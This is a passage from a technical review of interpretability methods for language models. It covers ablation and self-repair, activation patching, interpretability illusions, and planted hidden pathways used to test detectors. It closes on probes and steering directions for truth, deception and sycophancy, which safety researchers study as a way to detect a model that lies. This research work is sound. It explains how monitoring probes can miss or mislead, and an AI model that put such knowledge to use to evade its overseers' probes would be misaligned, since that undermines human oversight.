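Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that apparent self-repair is largely a steady response to the size of the change, and that the coupling behind it is already active before any ablation. An ablation compares only two states, with the component and without it, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on after a loss from one whose contribution varies in proportion to its input. To tell the two apart, Ahmad et al. changed the signal in steps.

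Their models judged short statements true or false, and each true statement had a false twin that differed only in the fact asserted. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons, the "core", that carried slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a'$ its activation on the twin, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a' - a$. They set the neuron to

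$$a(\lambda) = m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta.$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 at the neuron's ordinary value, 0 at the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes the statement from its twin, and −1 at the twin's value. At each dose they measured how much a later neuron $r$ contributed to the verdict. To do so, they replaced its activation with the one it has on the twin, with the core changed by the same dose there, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. Between doses of 1 and −1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

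$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

One neuron in Gemma 2 9B shows how such a line can be mistaken for repair. On true statements, it has an intercept of −0.33 and a slope of −0.73. It contributes −1.06 at the ordinary dose, so it pushes against the correct verdict in the intact model, and −0.33 at dose 0. A researcher who compares its contribution before and after removing the core's signal will measure a repair of 0.73, although the neuron has only stopped opposing a signal that is no longer there. Ahmad and colleagues call this neuron a counterweight. Of 81 later directions that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

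Every ordinary ablation has a place on the same scale. Setting the core neuron to a value $v$ amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

If a neuron holds 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false twin, replacing its value with the average, 2, is a dose of 0 on both. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, well past the twin's value. On the false statement it is a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal that the researcher meant to remove. Two ablations of the same neuron can therefore show different amounts of repair just because their doses differ. Mean ablation can also deliver a large dose when the two values of a pair are close, because the formula then divides by a small $\Delta$. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1.

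The evidence for this account is good on its own task but weaker beyond it. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ to within a median of 9 percent of each direction's range. This shows that the response is smooth but not necessarily linear, and a quadratic curve and simple interpolation both predicted those points better. Past −1 the response levels off. The main experiments measured only one kind of verdict at one token, and the later directions all had weights that write words related to truth or falsity. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the response in the cases checked, far less than in the earlier work. However, removing a head's output shortens the residual stream, whereas moving a neuron toward its value on another statement need not do so.

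Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small by varying two of the name movers. Seven of the ten circuit heads that this could affect followed a line, all with negative slopes. These included five backup name movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13, and the copy-suppression head, which had by far the steepest slope at −0.89. A negative slope doesn't prove opposition, because a backup that contributes more as the signal weakens also has one, and the backups in the experiment by Gong and colleagues supported the right name before any removal. The account seems to fit copy suppression better than backup. It also doesn't cover components that do almost nothing in the intact model and become active only after an ablation, and Ahmad and colleagues say that their results don't rule out such components.

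If other parts of the intact model were already cancelling some of the component's contribution, the ablation result is partly right. The small drop in performance reflects the component's small net contribution.

### Why patching can succeed where ablation fails

Patching and ablation can disagree even in a network where nothing reacts to a change. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified model in which components add terms to a decision score:

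$$s(x) = b + \sum_i \beta_i\, \alpha_i(x).$$

Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is how active component $i$ is on input $x$, $\beta_i$ is how strongly it affects the score, and the sign of $s$ determines the answer. Patching component $i$ from input $A$ into a run on input $B$ changes the score by

$$\beta_i\left[\alpha_i(A) - \alpha_i(B)\right],$$

while setting it to zero changes the score by

$$-\beta_i\, \alpha_i(B).$$

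The effect of patching depends on how the component's activation differs between the two inputs, while the effect of ablation depends only on its activation at $B$. The size of one effect does not limit the size of the other.

An example of the redundant case has three components with $\beta = 1$, each with activity 1 on $A$ and −½ on $B$, and $b$ equal to ½. The score is 3.5 on $A$ and −1 on $B$.

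| Change to the run on B | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | negative |
| Patch one component from A | 0.5 | positive |
| Set one component to zero | −0.5 | negative |
| Set two components to zero | 0 | undecided |
| Set all three to zero | 0.5 | positive |

Patching any single component flips the answer, but ablating any single component does not. Researchers with correct measurements would therefore call each component decisive if they had only the patching results, and dispensable if they had only the single-ablation results.

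Ablation can also have an effect when patching has none. If a component's activity is −2 on both inputs, patching it from one input to the other changes nothing, but setting it to zero raises the score by 2, for example from −1 to 1.

These formulas are exact only when removing one component leaves the others unchanged. In a real transformer layer, the MLP's input includes the attention heads' output, an interaction that the simplified model omits. Khemais checked the predictions on small transformers trained on artificial tasks, and the simplified model described the edited networks less well where this interaction was larger.

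### The value that replaces the component

In the same simplified model, replacing a component's activity with any value $c$ changes the score by $\beta_i[c - \alpha_i(B)]$. Zero ablation, mean ablation and patching use different choices of $c$, so they need not change the score by the same amount.

A small experiment on Gemma 2 2B shows how much the result can depend on that choice. One SAE feature in layer 12 responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. On 2,000 artificial sequences containing a repeat, setting the output of head 3 in that layer to zero cut the feature's activation by 57 percent, while replacing the output with its average over the same sequences raised the activation by 7 percent. Taken alone, the first result would look like clear evidence that the head drives the feature. Under mean ablation, ablating any one head in the layer changed the feature's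 activation by no more than about 14 percent in either direction.

The zero result is suspect because an output of exactly zero is unlike anything the head produces on ordinary text. The mean result isn't clear evidence of no effect either, because all the sequences contain a repeat and the average may retain part of what the head writes in response to one. In the extreme case where every reference input belongs to the class under test, the formula of Ahmad and colleagues gives an average dose of 1, which means no change. Replacing the head's output with its output on sequences without a repeat would be a fairer test. The mean result would also occur if several heads each contributed a little, or if any one of them were enough.

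The activation of a different feature in the same layer fell by about 30 percent when head 6's output was set to zero, and by about as much when the output was set to its average. This agreement between two methods is better evidence than the larger effect that appeared under only one method.

### What joint ablation adds

Mueller recommends two remedies for redundant causes. The first is to ablate a component where it is active and also raise its activation where it is normally inactive, which can reveal one of several sufficient causes. The second is to intervene on sets of components, though testing every set is impossible. Even the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, before counting larger sets.

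Gong and colleagues shorten the search by starting from a set $\mathcal{S}$ that is already known to matter, such as the three name movers. They ablate each remaining head $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once with $\mathcal{S}$ removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid \mathcal{S}\ \text{removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of the change in the model's output. This takes two tests per head plus two shared reference runs, or 284 in all for GPT-2 small.

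They also prove that no measurement of single components in the intact model can always replace this test. A backup and a useless component can have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects until the primary component is removed. The score separated the eight documented backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.94 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), compared with 0.67 for the best method using only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40, so these backups respond to the loss of the name movers and not to damage in general.

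The method is less proven elsewhere. Gong and colleagues compared the ranking with a direct measure of repair in twelve tests on four groups of heads. The two agreed in direction in eleven of the tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

The search also needs a starting point. Self-repair usually makes up for only part of the loss, so ablating the primary component alone still has some effect. In true overdetermination, ablating one component may have no effect. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, where several causes of one effect usually add up and each makes a measurable difference.

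In a joint ablation, each additional component removed takes the network further from the states it reaches on ordinary inputs, and removing enough components will break any network. A large joint effect is therefore evidence of redundancy only if it exceeds both the sum of the separate effects and the effect of removing comparable sets of components.

### Which null results are informative

Suppose removing component $A$ changes nothing, even though the ablation took effect and the metric could have registered a loss. At least four structures would produce this result. The table shows the change in output for a simple version of each, where $P$ is the other component involved.

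| Structure | Remove A | Remove A and hold P at its original value | Remove A and P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing uses A | 0 | 0 | same as removing P alone |
| A and P both supply the answer, and one is enough | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| P takes over when A is missing | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| P cancels what A writes | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Holding $P$ at its original activation shows whether it changed in response to the ablation. Joint ablation then distinguishes a backup from a counterweight, and it is the only test in the table that detects a second source that was already active before the ablation. Both tests depend on having identified the right $P$.

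A null result is the strongest evidence that a component is unused when the component has little direct effect on the output and ablating it still makes no difference after researchers freeze later components, change the replacement value or also remove its likely substitutes. Null results are also stronger late in a network, where few computations remain that could compensate for a loss. For example, BERT predicted words no worse after researchers removed information about phrase boundaries from its last layer.

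The novelty heads in Llama-3.1-70B are an intermediate case. Removing 800 of them at once did less harm than removing random heads, so they were not simply compensating for one another, but heads outside the set might have compensated for all of them. The argument usually starts from much weaker evidence, a single ablation of a middle-layer head with a large direct effect. If the output barely changes, the model can work without that head but may still rely on it when it is present.

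## Whether a successful intervention shows how the model itself works

When an intervention changes a model's answer as intended, the model may not normally compute the answer through the part that was changed, though researchers usually conclude that it does. For example, the fourth unit added to the three-unit network was 0 on every input but could turn the output on when the experimenter set it to a value it never takes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the usual conclusion can also be wrong when every value comes from an ordinary run.

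### Patching a direction the model does not use

Their example is a network with one input $x$, three hidden units and an output $y$:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The network returns its input, which reaches the output only through $h_3$. Patching $h_1$ with its value from a run on another input has no effect because no later computation uses it. Patching $h_2$ the same way also has no effect because $h_2$ is 0 in both runs.

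Researchers often patch a direction instead of whole units, since models seem to store many concepts as directions spread over many neurons. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they shift the activation $h$ along $v$ until it matches the activation $h'$ from the other run in that direction, and leave everything else alone:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\, v.$$

Now let $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the two units that had no effect separately. Patching from a run with input $x'$ gives

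$$h_{\text{patched}} = \left(\tfrac{x + x'}{2},\ \tfrac{x' - x}{2},\ x\right), \qquad y = 2 \cdot \tfrac{x' - x}{2} + x = x'.$$

With $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, the hidden units become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 5. The patch produces the same output as changing the input from 1 to 5, yet $h_3$ is still 1. The two runs differ along $v$ only because of $h_1$, and the patch uses that difference to change $h_2$, which, unlike $h_1$, affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call $h_1$ disconnected, $h_2$ dormant, and the apparent discovery of a mechanism an interpretability illusion.

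MLP layers can have many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activity don't affect this output. Makelov and colleagues looked for an illusion in the layer 8 MLP, using the sentences about John and Mary. To predict the right name, the model uses information about which name came first. Earlier work had found that attention heads pass on this information and that the layer 8 MLP contributes little.

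The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by optimizing the effect of patching it. They measured how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the other name, and how often it changed the model's answer.

| What they patched | Reduction in the lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
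| Only the part of it that affects the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part of it that does not | 0% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name mover heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP layer lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, while the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The researchers also found an effective direction in the MLP layer after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so finding an effective direction in a layer doesn't show that the layer has learned a mechanism. They expect similar directions in most MLP layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

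The numbers in the table are also consistent with the layer holding two signals that cancel. In the small network, the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ contributes $x$ to the output and the direction $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ contributes $-x$. Patching only the first changes the output because the two contributions no longer cancel, while patching both leaves it unchanged. Makelov and colleagues can't rule out cancellation for any particular layer, but they think it unlikely that strong signals would cancel almost exactly in layer after layer.

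### The dispute over the word "illusion"

The developers of DAS and several colleagues objected. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that removing the disconnected part of a direction is a bad test, because the direction the network really uses can fail it too. (The argument was a friendly one: Atticus Geiger, an author of the reply, is also an author of the published version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).)

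In the small network, the output reads activations along $(0, 2, 1)$. The direction of $h_3$ is $(0, 0, 1)$, and the part of it that the output reads is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. With $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, patching $h_3$ gives an output of 5. Patching with only the part that the output reads gives 1.8, which is a fifth of the change from the full patch. By this test, the route the model actually uses would count as an illusion.

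The figure of one fifth holds only if the remaining part keeps its reduced length. The patching formula assumes a direction of length 1, and rescaling gives $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, which restores the full effect, although a footnote in the reply predicts that rescaling would make the loss larger. But in this network the test can't separate $h_3$ from the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, with or without rescaling. With rescaling, the misleading direction leaves the same vector as $h_3$ and so also passes. Without it, the misleading direction keeps 40 percent of its effect, twice as much as $h_3$.

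Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that activations vary with the inputs, and that later layers need not read all of this variation. This seems right, and it means that a disconnected part is normal even in a direction the model uses. The disconnected part becomes suspicious when removing it eliminates most of the effect and patching the whole layer does nothing, as in GPT-2's MLP layer.

They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The patch changed only 4.2 percent of answers, which looks to them like a failed search, since their own studies routinely reach much higher figures, around 85 percent in one case. The reduction in the right name's lead can also be misleading. If the name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead in log-odds halves but the answer stays the same. In these sentences, however, the average lead was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, so halving it is a sizable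 effect for one direction in one layer. Makelov and colleagues prefer this measure because several components usually contribute to the answer, and three patches of that size would reliably change it.

Wu and colleagues agree with Makelov and colleagues that the layer's neurons carry almost no information about name order, but the two groups disagree about what counts as a mechanism. Makelov and colleagues concede that if the small network's hidden layer is described in rotated coordinates, the "illusory" direction takes over the role of $h_3$. Calling that direction unused therefore assumes that the three original units are the right ones. In a transformer, a similar change of coordinates would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream. Heads and MLP layers often do recognizably different jobs, which is a good practical reason to keep them apart but doesn't prove that they are the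 correct units.

### Where a fact is and where editing works

The same gap between a successful change and the model's own mechanism appeared in research on how models recall facts. Causal tracing uses activation patching to look for the layers involved in recalling a fact. The researcher adds noise to the subject of the fact, restores the clean activations of a few layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. ROME, an editing method, changes a fact by altering the output weights of a single MLP layer. Its developers chose that layer based on average tracing results.

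Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether edits work better in the layers where tracing locates the fact being edited. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 in layer 6, where ROME edits by default, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent.

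ROME's average success score is above 96 percent in every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also holds for other editing methods. Across four methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance in edit success on average. Adding the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. The largest gain was on an artificial task that used the same noisy input as tracing.

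Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows which activations carry the fact during a run, whereas editing tests where a change can best override it. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, a strong enough addition in one layer can outweigh the additions from several others.

The work on illusions suggests how an edit can succeed in a layer that never stored the fact. ROME adds a rank-one term to an MLP layer's output weights, $W' = W + ab^\top$, so on neuron activity $h$ the layer's output changes by $(b \cdot h)\,a$. Patching a direction $v$ changes it by $(v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,Wv$, where $h'$ is the activity patched in. In both cases, activity along one direction determines how much the output changes along another. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's edits with a one-direction intervention, which stopped working almost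 entirely when they removed its disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed by creating a new pathway through the layer, so its success is not evidence that the layer stored the fact.

Causal tracing may also be too unstable to predict much. In examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt phrased the fact. Such noise would weaken any real correlation with editing.

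The mismatch also doesn't appear in every model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words over several passes. In LLaDA, the tracing effect and edit success rose and fell together across layers, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing kept working in layers where the tracing effect had already declined. Three localization methods agreed closely on both models, so a bad tracing result probably doesn't explain the difference. The high correlation for LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares whole layers, while they compared individual facts within a layer.

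### Harmless and harmful departures from ordinary states

Patching often creates a state that never occurs in an ordinary run, even when each of its individual values does. Suppose a model's activations fill a disk of radius $r$ around the origin. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disk because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the center. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that exhaustive patching of single coordinates produces such states for nearly every shape the activations could fill. They also measured departures from the ordinary range caused by three common techniques: adding a mean difference, substituting an SAE's reconstruction, and DAS.

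Some of these departures are harmless. If a patch adds a vector $\delta$ with $W\delta = 0$ for the next weight matrix $W$, that matrix gives the same output as before. Other departures are harmful, or "pernicious" in their terms, because they activate a hidden pathway, one that stays silent on ordinary inputs. Their example is a small network that sorts activations into classes A and B:

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),$$

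$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The answer is A if the three units sum to more than 0. Each class has two ordinary activations. The average for A minus the average for B is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adding this vector to a B activation should turn the answer into A.

| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
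|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both interventions succeed, but the first works only through $u_3$, which is 0 on every ordinary input. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count both as confirmations.

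One proposed safeguard is to move the altered activation to the nearest point between ordinary ones. For the first intervention, this gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, the average of the two ordinary A activations. There $u_3$ is inactive and the answer goes back to B. An activation halfway between two ordinary ones isn't necessarily ordinary itself, so the failure to produce A is ambiguous.

A hidden pathway may also have no effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context value that favors it. The first intervention still yields A when the context value is 0.5, but it yields C when the value is 0.9, even though 0.9 alone would not produce C in an ordinary run. A safety intervention could fail in this way on an untested prompt.

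Grant and colleagues reduced the departures by adding a penalty to DAS training that keeps patched activations close to the average of ordinary activations that should have the same meaning. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to ordinary ones without making the patches less accurate. But a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway. The researchers have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones, partly because whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being made. If a patch works through a hidden pathway, that undermines a claim about how the model normally works, but not the claim that the patch can control the model's answers.

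### Detecting a hidden pathway

To test a detector, one needs to know which successes came through a hidden pathway, and in a normal model nobody does. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by planting the pathways themselves in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose between "is" and "are", or between "he" and "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that". A planted unit computes

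$$a(x) = \text{ReLU}(u \cdot \tilde{x} - b),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the input to a later MLP layer, $u$ is a chosen direction and $b$ is slightly more than the largest value of $u \cdot \tilde{x}$ on any test prompt. The unit is therefore silent until an intervention pushes the model past its usual range. If a successful intervention fails once the planted units are off, it had worked through the wrong mechanism.

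An unusually large distance from ordinary activations did not work as a warning sign that a patch had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures had AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46, below chance, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to ordinary activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen think a small change to the activation was enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often took a larger one.

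Their detector looks at later layers instead. It repeats the intervention while holding each later MLP neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs that end in the same answer. If $D$ is the chosen answer's lead after the intervention and $D_{\text{clamped}}$ is its lead when the neurons are held in range, the score is

$$\frac{\max(0,\ D - D_{\text{clamped}})}{\text{typical lead in ordinary runs}}.$$

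A high score means the answer depended on unusual activity. When the planted pathways drove individual neurons out of range, the detector's AUC was between 0.82 and 1.00 on every model and task. The high AUC is partly by design, because for one kind of pathway, clamping is nearly the same as switching the planted units off.

Liu and Chen then built a harder kind, which spreads its signal over 128 neurons and keeps each neuron within its usual range, so only the combination is abnormal. On the three larger models, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. A variant that also moves each layer's activity toward that of similar ordinary runs had an AUC of 0.73 to 0.85 in most of those cases, but it was at chance for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B (0.48).

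The experiment also showed that an optimized search readily finds shortcuts. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the easier pathways, 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. On "is" and "are", where the model's own signal is stronger, the share ranged from almost none in GPT-2 to about three quarters in one Qwen setting. A penalty on unusual activity in later layers cut the share for pronouns in GPT-2 from nearly all to under 5 percent, but also lowered the success rate from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. Liu and Chen didn't try the penalty on the larger models.

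In unmodified models, the detector flagged at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions with standard methods. The exception was DAS when it was barred from the main directions of variation. In that case, about 30 percent of the successes on "is" and "are" in Qwen2.5-7B depended on out-of-range activity. These may be real illusions, but clamping can also make later layers react in ways that distort the score. The low rate elsewhere is only partly reassuring, because at the same alarm threshold the detector caught 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes through the easier planted pathways but at most 2.6 percent through the harder kind. The detector also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway through attention.

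### Placebo directions

A patch that stays within the ordinary range can still fail to support the claim if patching something else works equally well. Researchers often compare a direction with random ones of the same size, but this is a weak test because most random directions have little to do with the task. A placebo direction, which represents a related concept, is a stricter control.

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a 2026 study of a chess-playing transformer with 270 million parameters, used a placebo direction. In chess, a piece is absolutely pinned when it may not move because it shields its king from an enemy rook, bishop or queen. A linear probe detected these pins much better in the trained model than in an untrained one, and patching along the pin direction changed the trained model's estimate of who was winning. The placebo direction represented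 a broader concept, a king in line with an enemy rook, bishop or queen, whether or not a piece is pinned. Patching along it at equal strength changed the estimate more, although the two directions were nearly at right angles.

The model may still represent pins and use them, but the effect on its estimate no longer shows this, because a direction for something else has a larger effect of the same kind. The result also depended on which output was measured. Patching often moved the estimate into a different bracket but rarely changed the move the model recommended. If the claim is that pins guide the model's play, the recommended move is the more relevant measure.

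### Moving a head's state to another prompt

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied a similar control to attention heads. Researchers often assign a head a role, such as "selects addition", when removing it damages the behavior, a probe can decode the task from its activation, and restoring its original activation repairs the damage. If the head carries the choice of operation, inserting its activation while the model processes another prompt should also make the model choose that operation there.

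The clearest case is time arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B. Ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of task. Restoring the leading head's activations on the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage. Quirke then moved this head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, an apparent success, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The activation had carried over something about its original prompt, but nothing specific to addition.

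None of the other heads or sets of heads in the main comparison transferred an operation cleanly either. Some had almost no effect, some moved the answer in the wrong direction, and the rest had about as much effect as the controls. The full test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

These failures would be stronger evidence if the method had clearly succeeded where a transferable state exists. Quirke tried it with a known task vector, which raised Qwen's success rate from 27 to 80 percent on prompts that did not specify the task. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, which is the condition under which the heads were tested. In a tiny transformer trained for the purpose, a transferred state did override the instruction, but only one of three training runs produced a state suitable for the test.

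A head can also contribute to addition without carrying an "add" signal that would work in other prompts. For instance, it might supply information that is useful only in its own prompt. Quirke's result is therefore evidence against calling these heads operation selectors, but it doesn't show that the model computes the answer without them.

### What a success has to be joined with

In the network with three hidden units, two checks show that the patch is misleading. Recording $h_2$ on ordinary inputs shows that it is always 0, so the network's normal output can't come from it. Recordings can't show whether the output comes from $h_1$ or $h_3$, because the two always hold the same value. But setting $h_3$ to 0 in an ordinary run changes the output from $x$ to 0, so the signal must pass through $h_3$.

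A claim about a large model's mechanism needs the same combination of evidence. On ordinary prompts, the activations should vary along the part of the direction that later layers read, and removing that variation should weaken the behavior unless a backup mechanism takes over. The patch should still work when later neurons stay within their usual range, and it should have a larger effect than a placebo of equal strength. A direction found by optimization also needs testing on new prompts, because DAS can learn to reproduce one particular answer. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts in their experiment on facts. Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a direction may simply return the other fact's answer.

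The residual-stream direction for name order in GPT-2 small meets much of this standard. It clearly separates the two orders on ordinary sentences. The heads already known to supply this information write to it, and 91 percent of its length lies in directions that the name mover heads read, compared with about half for a random direction. Patching it changed three quarters of the answers on sentences with new names and templates. Wu and colleagues, who object to calling such results illusions, located the signal in the same place. Their patches changed about 11 percent of answers just before layer 8 and about 69 percent just after it.

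## Probes for truth and deception compared with steering

Safety researchers would most like to trust directions for truth and deception. If a model represents whether a statement is true, a probe on that representation might detect a lie that isn't apparent from the output, and steering along the same direction might prevent it. Probes separate true statements from false ones, often almost perfectly, but directions that detect truth about equally well can differ several-fold in how much steering along them changes a model's answers.

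### Two truth directions from the same statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", using LLaMA-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. To find where a model represents whether a statement is true, they patched activations from a prompt that named Toronto into one that named Chicago. One group of activations that changed the model's true-or-false output was over the statement's last word and full stop, and they trained their probes there.

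They then derived two directions from the same activations. One was the weight vector of a logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe. The other was the difference of means, $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, which runs from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. As in the earlier two-coordinate example, the two can differ because logistic regression tilts away from an unrelated feature that overlaps with truth, while that feature averages out in the difference of means.

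To compare causal effects, they showed the model two translations with their labels, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" with the label "FALSE", and asked it to label a third. When the third was false, they added each direction to the activations at its end and measured

$$\text{effect} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}.$$

$PD$ is the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", averaged over true ($+$) or false ($-$) statements, and the star marks the steered run. An effect of 1 means the steered model labels false statements true as confidently as the unsteered model labels true ones. They also subtracted the directions from true statements. The table gives the results for three sets of training data.

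| Training text | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
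| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Logistic regression and difference-of-means truth probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. When used to steer the 13-billion-parameter model, though, the difference of means from the city statements had about five times the effect of logistic regression. In the 70-billion-parameter model, most of that gap disappeared, and logistic regression was slightly better at making the model treat true statements as false.

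Some of the gap comes from how Marks and Tegmark set the strength of each direction. They scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same probe score as the average true statement. If a probe's direction makes an angle $\phi$ with the difference of means, its scaled vector is $\cos\phi$ times as long as that difference. In the two-coordinate example, where later layers read only the first coordinate, the best probe has 45 percent of the mean difference's effect at equal length and 20 percent with this scaling. Scaling can't explain the whole gap, since Sadeghi and Becker controlled for strength and still found that directions closer to the mean difference steered more effectively.

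The probes in the last two rows of the table were trained on text that stated no facts and differed only in whether its final token was likely or unlikely. They were poor truth detectors overall, yet steering with the difference-of-means direction had an effect of 0.70 on false statements. This is probably because truth and text probability are strongly correlated (0.95) among the Spanish statements. The truth directions had somewhat larger effects, but a direction evidently doesn't have to represent truth to have an effect of this size.

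Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B for three properties: deception, high-stakes situations, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim). On new kinds of text, logistic regression narrowly detected deception best, with an AUC of 0.722 against 0.696 for the best difference of means, but the difference of means steered best. The order was the same for high-stakes situations but was reversed for sycophancy, where a difference of means taken at the last token detected best and a form of logistic regression that learns which tokens to weight gave the best steering direction.

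The reversal may have little to do with sycophancy. The sycophantic and honest replies shared a template and differed mainly in the final word, so averaging over the whole reply diluted the difference. The researchers never steered with the last-token direction, which had detected sycophancy best.

They also measured steering in two ways. They asked the model whether the assistant in a steered transcript was being deceptive, which is close to the test by Marks and Tegmark, and they had an AI judge rate replies the model wrote under steering. On role-play scenarios, the difference of means at double strength shifted the model's verdict by 0.349 on the scale above, but no direction or strength moved the judge's ratings of the model's own replies more than 1.3 points from a baseline of 6.7 out of 10. For sycophancy, one setting pushed the verdict away from "sycophantic" while the rating of the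 replies rose from about 1 to 9.4. A direction that changes how a model labels a statement or a transcript may therefore do little to what the model says, though each rating averages only 24 replies and nobody checked the judge against human raters.

### Which parts of a truth probe matter

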